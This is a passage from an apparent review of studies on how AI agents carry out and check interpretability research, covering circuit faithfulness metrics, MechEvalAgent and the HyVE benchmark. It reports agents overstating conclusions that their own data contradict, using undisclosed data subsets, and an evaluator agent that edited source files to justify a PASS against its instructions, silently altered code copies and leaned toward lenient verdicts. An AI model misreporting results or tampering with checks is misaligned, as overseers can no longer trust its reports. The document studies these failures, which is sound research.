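The faithfulness score of even a carefully tested circuit depends on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to obtain a score of 87% for the IOI circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recomputed that score with small changes to the method. The score rose substantially when they ablated the connections between components instead of whole components. In one version the median was well above 100%, meaning the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the full model does. The score fell when they replaced activations with ones from another prompt instead of an average, or when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit favored the wrong name.

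The order of the arithmetic matters too. Suppose that the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and that the circuit alone has 3.0 and 1.0. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then took the percentage, which here gives

$$\frac{(3.0 + 1.0)/2}{(4.0 + 0.5)/2} \approx 89\%$$

Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores this way on the real circuit. They found that scores varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual ones.

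Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven well-known studies and found that no two were the same. The ablation method affects which components end up in a circuit, even where the true algorithm is known. In a tiny transformer compiled from a program, one connection carried only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero broke the model, but replacing its value with one from another input changed nothing. Whether it belongs to the "correct" circuit depends on the ablation. Miller and colleagues warn that overlap with a published circuit can mislead if its discoverers used a different ablation method from the one under test. In the six tasks, the agent did not have to find the components, but the published lists determined which ones it had to explain.

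The choice of example sentences is another source of variation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) drew 100 resampled datasets for each task and ran automated circuit discovery on each one. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The circuits were highly unstable under nearly every change the researchers tested, including resampling and paraphrasing. The discovery algorithms were only part of the cause, because even exact patching effects varied widely from one IOI sentence to the next. *Certified Circuits* (2026) also reports that swapping in equivalent examples can produce a substantially different circuit.

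Better methods remove some of this instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduces a method that finds more consistent circuits across samples from one dataset, with about the same faithfulness as the standard method. It also reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so part of the variation comes from the model.

Most of these comparisons count connections, and the list of heads may be more stable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites 2024 work in which the IOI circuit carried over to prompts that its proposed algorithm should not be able to handle. The circuit kept all of its components and needed only some additional connections. This supports the localization more than the explanation, which the agent had to match, because the model succeeded where the published algorithm should fail.

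### Recall and guesswork

The agent may also have memorized some of the answers. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 to list the heads of the IOI circuit and their roles, with no tools or web access. The model cited the original paper and put at least 16 of the 18 heads under the right role. Its main mistake was adding two heads to the duplicate token group. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, though less accurately.

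A reader of the agent's output would have had trouble noticing that Claude, the model behind both systems, could already recite most of the published answer. Claude did not mention during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's vocabulary, although the one-shot system did call head 9.9 a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published answer perfectly, so an imperfect score doesn't prove that a system worked the answer out. Perhaps Claude recalls the roles when someone asks about the IOI circuit by name, but not when it has to explain "layer 9, head 9" from a set of sentences and measurements.

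An agent can also guess a circuit's published explanation without remembering it. When the researchers asked about Entity Tracking, Claude said in every attempt that it did not know the circuit. It then said that such a circuit would need to tie each object to its box, recognise which box the question is about, look up that box and copy the object, which is close to the published account. Its guess about location was poor. It suggested that similar circuits do their retrieval in layers 8 to 11, whereas the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29. But the agent is given the locations and earns its points for the functions. Few circuits have published explanations, and the same roles recur in them (heads that copy names, colours or letters, heads that detect repetition), so a well-informed guess has a good chance of being right.

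To separate recall from reasoning, the researchers corrupted the evidence. They shuffled the numbers in each tool's output and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{original result} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled result}$$

The agent receives the true results at $\alpha = 0$ and only shuffled ones at $\alpha = 1$. If Claude were reciting the IOI paper, its score should hardly depend on $\alpha$. The scores of both the agent and the one-shot system dropped substantially once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so neither was simply reciting the paper.

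Below that level the scores barely changed. The agents may have filled the gaps from memory, or the true pattern may still have been visible. The second explanation is plausible. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.70 and the shuffle moves this value to "umbrella". At $\alpha = 0.6$, "Mary" still has about 0.28 and "umbrella" has 0.42. An attentive reader would see that only "Mary" occurs in the sentence, and would be surer of the true pattern after several prompts, each with a different wrong word. At $\alpha = 0.9$, "Mary" has only 0.07 and "umbrella" has 0.63.

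The drop at high noise also does not rule out that the agent relied on memory. Its instructions told it to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so a model that obeyed them would follow scrambled results even if it remembered the right answer. Memory could also help it interpret good data without overriding bad data. The test covered only the IOI task. A cleaner check would use circuits that no model can have read about, such as synthetic ones with a known answer.

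### Comparing heads by swapping them

Haklay and colleagues also propose a score that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging them should hardly change what the model writes. A head's weights divide into a part that determines where it attends (KQ, for key and query) and a part that determines what it writes once it attends there (OV, for output and value). For each pair of heads, the researchers swapped the KQ parts, measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, and then did the same with the OV parts. Their measure of change was the Jensen–Shannon distance, the square root of a divergence (JSD) that is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The distance between two heads, measured on 40 examples, is the average of the two effects:

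$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

The silhouette score then rates a grouping. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.4$ scores 0.75. If the agent had put that head in the other group, $a$ and $b$ would be swapped and the score would be −0.75. A grouping's score is the average of its heads' scores.

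| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean (best) | One-shot, mean (best) | Kendall's τ (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 (<0.01) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.81) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 (0.02) |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 (0.02) |
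| Entity Tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 (<0.01) |

Greater-Than is missing, presumably because all of its attention heads belong to one group, with no other group to compare them to. Kendall's τ measures whether groupings that score higher here also agree more closely with the published groups. It is 1 when the two rankings are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated.

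In every case, random groupings score well below zero and the published groupings score above zero, so the distance captures something about function. It even lends some support to the Entity Tracking key, whose groups score 0.17, while no grouping from either system scores above zero. The heads labeled value fetchers in the key may belong together even if that description does not fit many of them.

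On Acronyms, the researchers used the score itself to pick each system's best grouping from several. Those best groupings scored 0.30, almost double the published one, but the averages were about zero. On Colored Objects, the published groups scored only 0.02, no better than the one-shot system's average.

The swap measure does not track expert agreement on Pythia-160M, where τ is close to zero. The key may contribute to this. Four of its seven groups contain a single head, and the silhouette score by convention gives such a head zero, however distinctive it is. Two of those heads do much the same thing, lowering the model's confidence in a name that appeared earlier, but the key separates them because one suppresses the wrong name and the other the right one. A poor match with this key therefore does not show that the swap measure is wrong, though good matches elsewhere support the measure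 only to the extent that those keys are sound.

Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and suggest using it to choose the most coherent of several runs. Two heads may look alike under this method only because neither affects the output much, so swapping them changes little even if their functions differ. The method also scores only the grouping, so an agent that sorted every head correctly but described each group wrongly would get the same score as one that understood the circuit.

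## Checking agents' replications by running their code

Haklay and colleagues graded an agent against published explanations, some of which were themselves doubtful. Bai and colleagues, in work listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, instead checked whether an agent's own experiments support what it wrote about them. Their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, is also an agent (Anthropic's Claude Code with a set of instructions). It reads a project's plan, code and report, runs the code, and has a fresh session of the model repeat the experiment.

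A project can pass this check even if its conclusions about the model are wrong. The evaluator's checklist does not include comparing an agent's circuit with the published one. The results are therefore better evidence of whether the agents worked soundly and reported honestly than of whether they recovered the original finding.

### Thirty projects

The evaluator examined thirty research projects, ten of each kind.

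- In the replication tasks, an agent investigated a behaviour that human researchers had already explained. IOI, Acronyms and Greater-Than were among them. So were a small transformer trained on modular addition, which solves it with trigonometric identities, and a model that classifies brackets as balanced or unbalanced.
- In the open-ended tasks, an agent investigated a question with no established circuit, such as how a model represents sarcasm or why it struggles to write a requested number of words.
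- The human-written repositories contain the code for published interpretability papers, including one on locating and editing facts in GPT models and one on a chess-playing network.

The prompts for both replication and open-ended tasks suggested possible methods, but replication prompts also gave the agent the hypothesis and experimental setup, while open-ended prompts gave only the question. The sarcasm prompt told the agent to identify a "precise circuit" that reproduces the behaviour, which implies that such a circuit exists. An agent that found none would have had to report missing its goal, so the wording may have encouraged positive conclusions.

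The agents worked in Scribe and submitted a plan, code, walkthrough and report. Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *MechEvalAgent*, an earlier account of the project, explain that without a common format, comparing two agents soon becomes a matter of comparing their presentation styles. The plan had to include the expected outcomes and record how the hypothesis changed. Human papers usually leave out such changes, but a reviewer can use this record to see whether an agent revised its ideas when the evidence went against them.

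### The checklist

The evaluator answers a series of questions with PASS or FAIL and gives a short reason for each. Bai and colleagues group the questions under three dimensions.

| Dimension | Part | What earns a PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Consistency | Conclusions match the recorded results; the code carries out every step of the plan; effects are not negligible; the report justifies its main choices and gives error bars or significance tests |
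| Coherence | Instruction following | The plan pursues the goal and the methods set out in the prompt |
| Reproducibility | Execution | Each block of code runs, computes what the description says, does not duplicate another block and serves the project's goal |
| Reproducibility | Replication | A fresh session can rebuild the experiment, gets stable numbers within 5% of the originals and reaches the same conclusions |
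| Generalizability | Findings and methods | The finding holds for a new model and for new data; a newly proposed method works on a similar task |

For the replication, a new session of the same model receives the plan and the code walkthrough but not the report, because an agent that had seen the conclusions might copy them or work backwards from them. The new session repeats the experiment and writes its own report. A separate evaluator then compares the two reports and checks whether the new session relied on outside sources or remembered facts. This process can expose a missing step or an undocumented choice, but it is less likely to expose a misconception that both sessions share because they run on the same model.

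Generalizability is the easiest dimension to pass. The evaluator gets up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or dataset, and one confirming example is enough. Tan acknowledged in his talk that human reviewers also disagree about whether the method, the finding about a particular model, or the broader concept should carry over.

The evaluator assessed each project three times, and a FAIL in any run counted as a failure on that item. This rule catches problems the evaluator misses in one run, but it also keeps every false alarm. If the evaluator wrongly failed any given item 5% of the time and the runs were independent, a faultless project would have about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm across the ten reproducibility items and three runs. The real runs were not independent, since on most items all three gave the same verdict for over 90% of the projects, so the rule inflates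 the failure rates by less than this. Bai and colleagues also tried a majority vote, in which an item fails only if it gets a FAIL in at least two runs. Pass rates rose, and agreement with human judges increased to 89.4%.

### An IOI circuit that retained −4.2%

In the IOI replication, the agent carried out all five steps of its plan. To verify the circuit it had found, it computed how much of the model's performance the circuit retained:

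$$\frac{\text{average logit difference of the circuit}}{\text{logit difference of the full model}} \times 100 = -4.2\%$$

Wang and colleagues' circuit had retained 87% of the full model's logit difference. The agent's circuit had a negative percentage, which means that, on average, it gave the wrong name the higher score. If the full model's logit difference was close to the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, the difference for the agent's circuit was about −0.15, which makes the right name slightly less probable than the wrong one. The circuit did not do the task, but the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis.

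The evaluator failed the project on four of the five consistency items because the conclusion contradicted the result, the effect was worse than negligible, the agent chose its attention thresholds arbitrarily, and it reported no error bars. The project passed only the item on carrying out the plan. The human judge was less specific, noting only that the agent had not sufficiently justified its result.

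This result does not count against the published circuit. Miller and colleagues obtained scores below zero for the same circuit under some ablation settings, so the agent may have found many of the right heads and tested them badly. An experienced researcher would have suspected a fault and run the same verification on the 26 published heads. A score around zero would have meant that the verification was at fault, while a score of about 80% would have meant that the agent had chosen the wrong heads.

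Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have written what it remembered from its training data. This is possible, since Haklay and colleagues found that Claude can recite most of the IOI circuit when asked. But the agent's prompt also contained the hypothesis, so the agent could have repeated it from there.

Tan describes another IOI-style run in which the agent did not seem to know what a validation is. Its "validation" checked whether each component of the proposed circuit appeared on the list of components it had received as input, which did not test what the components do. *MechEvalAgent* attributes such cases to missing "meta-knowledge", meaning that the agents use words like "ablation" and "causality" without knowing what the procedures require.

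The same thing happened when there was no published conclusion to repeat. One agent looked for the circuit that lets a model recognise unanswerable questions, and claimed to have found important components. Disabling them had only 0.73 times the effect of disabling random components. Disabling important components should have a larger effect than disabling random ones, so the agent's own control experiment contradicted its claim.

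Other fields of automated research have the problem too. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by research agents, cites a case in which agents defended mechanisms that their own data contradicted. It also cites an investigation that recorded 114 integrity failures. In most of them, agents claimed work they had never done or gave numbers that conflicted with the recorded evidence. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no misrepresented results in the final papers of its two case studies.

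### A correlation from the first 20 examples

The agent in the Acronyms task made a subtler mistake. It reported a logit correlation of 0.66, presumably between the logits of its circuit and those of the full model. Its code computed this figure from the first 20 examples in the dataset, which the agent did not disclose. The fresh session followed the written instructions, used the full dataset and got 0.72. It found an overlapping circuit, but the two correlations differ by more than 8%, above the 5% tolerance. The discrepancy appeared in all three evaluation runs, but the human judge reported no issue.

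The agent gained nothing by this, since the full dataset gives the better number. Perhaps it cut the data down to test its code quickly and never restored the rest. The difference may also mean very little. If each example contributes one pair of values, the usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.66 from 20 examples runs from about 0.31 to 0.85, which easily includes 0.72. If the agent had reported the sample size and an interval, readers would have seen that 0.66 is an imprecise estimate and compatible with 0.72.

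Whether using an undisclosed subset counts as fabrication depends on the definition. *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any discrepancy between the methods in a paper and those in the code, or between the reported results and those the code produces. An undisclosed subset is a discrepancy in methods, so it counts under this definition even though the agent did compute the number. *Beyond fabrication* proposes a narrower definition, in which a number is fabricated if no experiment produced it. It calls a number misattributed if an experiment produced it but the paper assigns it to the wrong experiment, metric or run.

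Searching the logs for a reported number can expose one the agent invented, but if the agent misattributed a real number, the search finds it and seems to confirm the claim. Bai and colleagues give an example from the project on multilingual instructions. The agent credited a neuron with an average support value of +0.13 across the whole task, but the value came from the translation part alone. A human judge noticed this and the evaluator did not.

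Undisclosed shortcuts are also common outside interpretability. *Beyond Execution* (Yu et al., 2026) describes agents that silently shrink datasets, cut training budgets or replace a failed learning component with a lookup function. The code still runs without errors, so a test that only executes it won't detect these shortcuts.

### Failure rates for agents and for people

Over 90% of the thirty projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. These figures cover both agents' and people's work, so they are not failure rates for agents alone. More than 90% of thirty is at least 28 projects, so at least eight of the ten human-written repositories also had a reproducibility failure.

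| | Agent replications | Agent open-ended studies | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist items passed | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Projects without adequate error bars or significance tests | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Agreement between evaluator and human judge | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Average time for a human check | 1.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |

People's overall pass rate was less than four percentage points higher than the agents'. With ten projects per group, a gap this small could easily be due to chance. The pass rate also weights every item equally, so a duplicated block of code lowers it as much as a conclusion that contradicts the data.

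Agents and humans differed most clearly in statistics. None of the twenty agent projects reported adequate error bars or significance tests, while six of the ten human repositories did. This item appears to account for the whole 80% figure, since twenty agent projects and four human ones failed it, or 24 of 30. If Bai and colleagues counted both figures the same way, every project with any coherence failure also failed this item, and the six human repositories that passed it had no coherence failures. An agent might avoid this failure if its prompt asked for error bars, though it would still have to compute the right ones.

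Other coherence failures were rarer and more serious. Of the thirty projects, seven had code that did not match the plan, seven had insufficient justification, and two failed on effect size. Bai and colleagues report an average consistency failure rate of up to 27.3%. If that is the mean of the five items, only one project, the IOI replication, failed the item on whether conclusions match results. But the checklist categories overlap, and the evaluator could also record a contradiction as poor justification, so unsupported conclusions were probably more common than one in thirty.

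Reproducibility failures are harder to interpret because the category is broad. All three groups did badly on the execution items, which include redundant code. Agents often copied a block to run it on different inputs instead of writing a reusable function. The evaluator marked this as redundant, but the human judges mostly did not, and the evaluator and judges agreed about redundancy on only 30% to 40% of the projects. Copied code makes mistakes more likely when somebody edits one copy and forgets the rest, but it does not make a result irreproducible.

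The problems in the human repositories were mostly different. Gandikota and colleagues' paper on a method for erasing a concept from a language model included an analysis of the model's activations and a test of whether attacks could recover the concept, but the evaluator found no code for either in the repository. Nobody can rerun those experiments from the released files, though the missing code is not evidence that the results are wrong. In a repository by Prakash and colleagues on how models represent characters' beliefs, one notebook would not open because its file lacked a closing brace. Both the evaluator and the human judge caught this error.

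People published results that readers could not fully check, while some agents supplied numbers that refuted their own claims. A reviewer who opens the notebook can find the second problem more easily.

All the generalizability failures occurred in human repositories. Bai and colleagues explain that some of these repositories contained demonstration code written for a particular model architecture, which did not transfer easily, while the agents' tasks were not tied to one architecture. The difference therefore may not mean that the agents' findings were more general. The comparison is also uneven because the human projects had gone through whatever revisions their authors made before publication, while the agents' projects came straight from the agent.

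### How good is the evaluator?

Human judges assessed the same projects with the same checklist and instructions, and the evaluator agreed with them on more than 80% of items. High agreement is easy to reach because most items pass. The evaluator passed between 75% and 79% of them. An evaluator that always wrote PASS could easily agree with the human judges on three-quarters of items.

The issue counts are more informative, because an evaluator that always wrote PASS would have caught no issues. The human judges found 87 issues, and the evaluator caught 67 of them (77%). It also raised 51 that the humans had not.

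Bai and colleagues present the 51 issues as ones that people overlooked. Some clearly were, such as the undisclosed subset in Acronyms, but others may be differences of interpretation, like the one over redundant code. The evaluator alone found 55.3% of the issues in reproducibility, the category that includes redundancy, compared with 22.6% in coherence. The averages per project in the paper's appendix add up to a higher total, about 137 issues that only the evaluator raised, perhaps because they cover all three runs.

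In at least one disagreement, the evaluator's assessment was better supported than the human judge's. The judge criticised an agent for switching to a larger version of GPT-2 without giving a reason. The evaluator read the code and saw that the switch happened only if the first model failed to load. The change was therefore not arbitrary, though a reader would still want to know which model produced the results.

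To see whether access to the code mattered, Bai and colleagues restricted what the evaluator could use. In one test it saw only the final documentation, and in another it could read the whole project but run nothing. Agreement with the human judges fell to about 45%. The restricted evaluators marked too many items as failed, especially on generalizability, where they could not try the finding on a new model. Some of the drop may also come from the choice of items, because the test without execution left out the consistency items, on which the full evaluator agreed with humans 90% to 100% of the time in most groups.

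Running the code also misses some faults. *Beyond the Text* (2026) audited 96 repositories written by agents, by reading and running the code. Only 33 reproduced the numbers they reported. In eight of those 33, the code did not do what the paper claimed, so they would have passed a check that only reran the code. Across all 96, the most common faults were undocumented changes to the implementation (ten cases) and leakage of data or labels (seven), in which a model has access to information it is supposed to predict. Rerunning code with a leak produces the same inflated score. A rerun would also have reproduced the −4.2% in the IOI project, since the number was correct and only the conclusion was wrong.

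The human judgments are a weak basis for comparison. The three annotators were authors on the paper, so they had an interest in the evaluator's success and knew how they meant the checklist to work. Only one person judged each project, so there is no measure of how often two experts would have agreed. Without one, we can't tell whether 80% is close to the best any evaluator could achieve. The annotators also rated the evaluator's reasons above 4 out of 5 on average, but those ratings have the same weakness.

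The evaluator's own behaviour is a more serious concern. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a PASS, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter prompts almost eliminated these edits, but when asked to copy a project's code and run it unchanged, the evaluator occasionally ran only some of the functions or altered the copy without saying so. If it fixes a bug before running the code, it is no longer testing the project it reports on. Making the source files read-only and automatically comparing the copy with the original would guard against this better than adding another instruction.

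Bai and colleagues also noticed that Claude Code tended to avoid giving negative feedback and used ambiguities in the checklist to award a PASS. Goodfire had found the same optimistic bias in its experimenter agents, so using a similar agent as the checker adds a second source of that bias. Treating one FAIL among the three runs as an overall FAIL partly compensates, but it does not help when all three runs are too generous in the same way.

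*MechEvalAgent* calls this the "meta-evaluation problem", because someone has to evaluate the evaluator, and human judges are slow and miss things too. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) avoids part of the difficulty by planting errors. Its designers extract 50 claims from each agent-written report and corrupt some of them, for example by changing a value or a sample size, deleting a caveat, or adding a validation that the agent never ran. An auditing agent then uses the record of the experiments to try to identify the corrupted claims. Because the designers know what they changed, they can count both misses and false alarms. They also designed an experiment in which some machine-learning researchers search a corrupted report for errors with an auditing agent's help, while others have the code but no AI tools. However, planted errors are made by altering correct claims, so they may be easier to spot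 than natural errors such as the agent's "strongly supports".

### Hours per check

The human judges needed 2.2 hours per project on average, including rerunning the code and testing whether the findings generalise. Agent replications took an hour and human repositories took more than three, partly because the judges had to work out the goals and methods of the human projects from the accompanying papers. The evaluator usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human repository.

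A check can take so long that it defeats the purpose of automation. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes how reviewers of the AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers, spent hours tracing code and logs to find out what it had optimised, which took nearly as much effort as doing the research themselves. The paper proposes that a research agent should count as auditable only if verifying a claim takes far less effort than producing it, and that a system fails this standard if reviewers must rerun its experiments. The agents that Bai and colleagues tested would fail, although reruns in interpretability take few resources compared with most sciences. The standard also has a drawback, because some checks need a rerun. In the Acronyms project, a careful reader could have found the undisclosed subset in the code, but only a rerun could show how much it changed the result.

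The AutoInterp framework described earlier takes about two hours to produce a report on a question it selects. A human reviewer takes 2.3 hours to check each open-ended study, so even a full-time reviewer would fall behind a single such agent. The automated evaluator could keep up with four agents, but if it performed as it did on these thirty projects, it would miss nearly a quarter of the problems a person would find.

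## Explaining circuits whose answer is known by construction

Two problems limited what Haklay and colleagues could conclude from their six circuits. Parts of the published answers were doubtful, and Claude could recite one of those answers from memory. Building the model from a known program reduces both problems, because researchers then know in advance what each component does. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), Khan, Kohli and colleagues tested agents on 84 small transformers built this way. As in Haklay and colleagues' study, the agents received the list of components and had to explain them. The stronger agents usually worked out what a model was doing, but often without running an experiment that could have proved them wrong.

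### From a program to a transformer

The programs are in RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. One type of operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. Another selects some positions and averages their values, as an attention head does. Khan and colleagues' running example, called frac_prevs, computes at each position $i$ the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". It needs one operation of each type:

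$$\text{isx}_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if token } i \text{ is x} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \text{frac}_i = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} \text{isx}_j$$

For the input "c x a", the first operation gives 0, 1, 0 and the second gives 0, 1/2, 1/3.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that converts such a program directly into transformer weights. It turns each operation into an MLP or an attention head, arranges these in layers so that every value is computed before a later step uses it, and gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream. In the compiled version of frac_prevs, an MLP writes whether each token is "x", and a head in the next layer attends equally to all positions so far and averages the MLP's outputs. Twelve of the residual stream's 14 dimensions hold the encoded input, one holds the "x" signal and one holds the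 answer.

Compiled transformers look very little like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, so an interpretability method might succeed on them and fail on a real model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to imitate the compiled ones part by part. For frac_prevs, one training step could look like this:

1. Run the program on "c x a", but replace the "x" signal with the one from "x c a". The signal is now 1, 0, 0, so the output changes from 0, 1/2, 1/3 to 1, 1/2, 1/3.
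2. Make the same swap in the new transformer, in the MLP that is supposed to carry the "x" signal.
3. Adjust the transformer's weights to bring its output closer to the program's.

This still allows components without an assigned role to influence the output. To prevent that, Gupta and colleagues also swapped the activations of those components and penalised any change in the output. They gave the new models up to four heads per layer so that some heads would lie outside the circuit, and they trained their 16 main models until every swap on held-out data had the intended effect.

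The resulting weights are distributed much like those of normally trained models, but the intended circuits are slightly less certain to be correct than those of a compiled model. Gupta and colleagues found that zero-ablating some components outside the circuits affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, although zero ablation is an unreliable test.

The models are also tiny, and each performs a single task. Some evidence suggests that ordinary training can also produce such programs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) often recovered simple RASP programs from small transformers that were trained normally on algorithmic tasks and could handle inputs longer than those in their training data. They did not test large language models.

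### Five roles and an easy baseline

Khan and colleagues traced each component back to its step in the program, then gave it a short description and one of five tags.

| Tag | Type of component | Number | What the component does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | 72 | Transforms the value at each position separately |
| Combiner | MLP | 33 | Merges two or more signals into one |
| Indicator | MLP | 15 | Detects a property of a token |
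| Aggregator | Head | 32 | Summarises several positions, for example as a count |
| Router | Head | 11 | Moves content from one position to another |

The 163 components belong to 84 circuits, which average about two components each. The largest has ten. Khan and colleagues left out the IOI models in Gupta and colleagues' collection because agents might remember that circuit.

The tags are easier to guess than a choice of five suggests, because an agent knows whether it is looking at a head or an MLP. If it called every head an aggregator and every MLP a mapper, it would be right for

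$$\frac{32 + 72}{163} \approx 64\%$$

of the components without running anything.

The agent also has to describe each component in words and say what task the model performs. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compare these answers with the answer key, and the lower mark counts. Both judges were also among the models tested. Each marked its own task descriptions slightly higher than the other judge did, but they ranked the four models in the same order. On a sample of ten circuits, the judges' marks also agreed well with those of two human raters.

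Task accuracy is a weaker measure of interpretability than the other scores. The agent receives up to five examples of inputs and outputs, and if it sees "c x a" turn into 0, 1/2, 1/3, it can make a good guess at the task without examining the model's internals. Its instructions also give the examples priority if they conflict with what it found inside the model.

### One component through the loop

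Khan and colleagues call their harness HyVE, for "hypothesize, validate, explain". Their paper includes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it to study the MLP that detects "x".

In the observation stage, the agent planned measurements, then wrote and ran code for them. It compared the MLP's outputs for different letters. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from the others, while the outputs for "a", "b" and "c" were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart. The agent then hypothesised that the MLP detects "x" at every position.

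The validation stage requires a causal intervention. The agent replaced the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for a "c", and then did the reverse. If the hypothesis was right, the model should treat the altered token as the other letter. The two patches achieved about 97% and 99% of the full effect, so the agent accepted its hypothesis.

If the test had failed, the agent would have had to propose a new hypothesis. HyVE allows three hypotheses per component and five attempts at running code in each stage, and it instructs the agent to favour rejecting a hypothesis when the result is ambiguous. The agent sees the five tags only after it has studied every component, so they can't influence its hypotheses. Here it correctly chose "indicator".

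The head that computes the average was harder. One agent correctly described it as computing the running fraction, but added that it attends mainly to positions containing "x". The description earned half marks because the program averages evenly over all positions. (The retraining constrains the head's output and not its attention, so the trained head could have a mild preference for "x". Only its attention pattern would settle that.)

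The agent's test could not have caught the mistake. The agent planned to mean-ablate the head and see whether the damage varied with the running fraction. This can show that the head matters, which was already given in its instructions for every component on the list, but not how the head computes the fraction.

Causal scrubbing is a sharper test, which Barez and colleagues describe as replacing activations with ones from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. For example, the fraction of "x" tokens is 1/2 at both the second position of "x c" and the fourth position of "x c c x", but the count is one in "x c" and two in "x c c x". Suppose the agent copies the head's output from that position in "x c" to that position in "x c c x". If the head encodes a fraction, the model should still answer 1/2. If it encodes a count that the model later divides by the position, the answer should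 fall to 1/4.

### Scores for four models

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with three proprietary models and one smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code runs without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
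| Cost of the whole benchmark | $77 | $148 | $34 | Self-hosted |

An agent could get 64% by guessing from the type of component, so even Claude's 79% is only a moderate gain, and Qwen's 67% is barely one. The models differ more clearly in the quality of their descriptions. The best two averaged only slightly above 0.5, the score an agent would get if every description were partly right.

Differences of a few points between models mean little. When Khan and colleagues repeated the test three times on 31 of the circuits, Claude's task accuracy had a standard deviation of five points. Gemini still ranked first on that measure, and Qwen still ranked last.

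### Where the loop breaks

To find out which stage fails, a single author rated the agents' work on 17 components. Each of the three proprietary models had 16 hypotheses that its observations fully supported and one that they partly supported. Qwen had only seven fully supported hypotheses, and in the rest it added details that it had not observed. These ratings measure only whether a hypothesis follows from the evidence, so a well-supported hypothesis can still be false.

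Validation plans were weaker. On a scale where 2 means the experiment fully tests the hypothesis, GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. The two human raters agreed much less on plans than on final answers, so the exact averages are uncertain.

In one case, an agent studied a model that detects spam keywords. It saw that an MLP had high activations, mostly from a few neurons, and proposed that the MLP detects spam by collecting information from previous tokens, which an MLP cannot do. The agent planned to patch the MLP at the spam words, ablate one of the neurons and look for a drop in performance. Because the MLP does detect spam words, performance would probably have dropped, and the agent would have taken this as support for a hypothesis that is partly wrong.

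In another case, a model multiplied each number in a sequence by the sequence's length. An agent proposed that an MLP applies some non-linear transformation to each token and planned to test this by ablating the MLP's most active neurons, but almost any useful component would pass that test.

GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but 48% of its code runs ended in an error, and it left more components without a supported hypothesis than the other two proprietary models. Claude's code rarely crashed, but its plans tested less. Most of the errors across the four models were ordinary programming mistakes: arrays with the wrong shape, misuse of the supplied functions, positions off by one because of the special token at the start of each sequence, and failure to save results under the required name.

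When an agent runs out of attempts, HyVE keeps the agent's last hypothesis as a tentative explanation. The judges mark that explanation like any other, so an agent can earn full marks for a claim its experiments never supported.

### Right answers without causal tests

Khan and colleagues measured how much each stage contributes by removing it. Without the observation stage, the agent forms its hypotheses from the examples and the list of components. Without validation, its first hypothesis becomes the final answer.

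| | Task accuracy: full | No observation | No validation | Description quality: full | No observation | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
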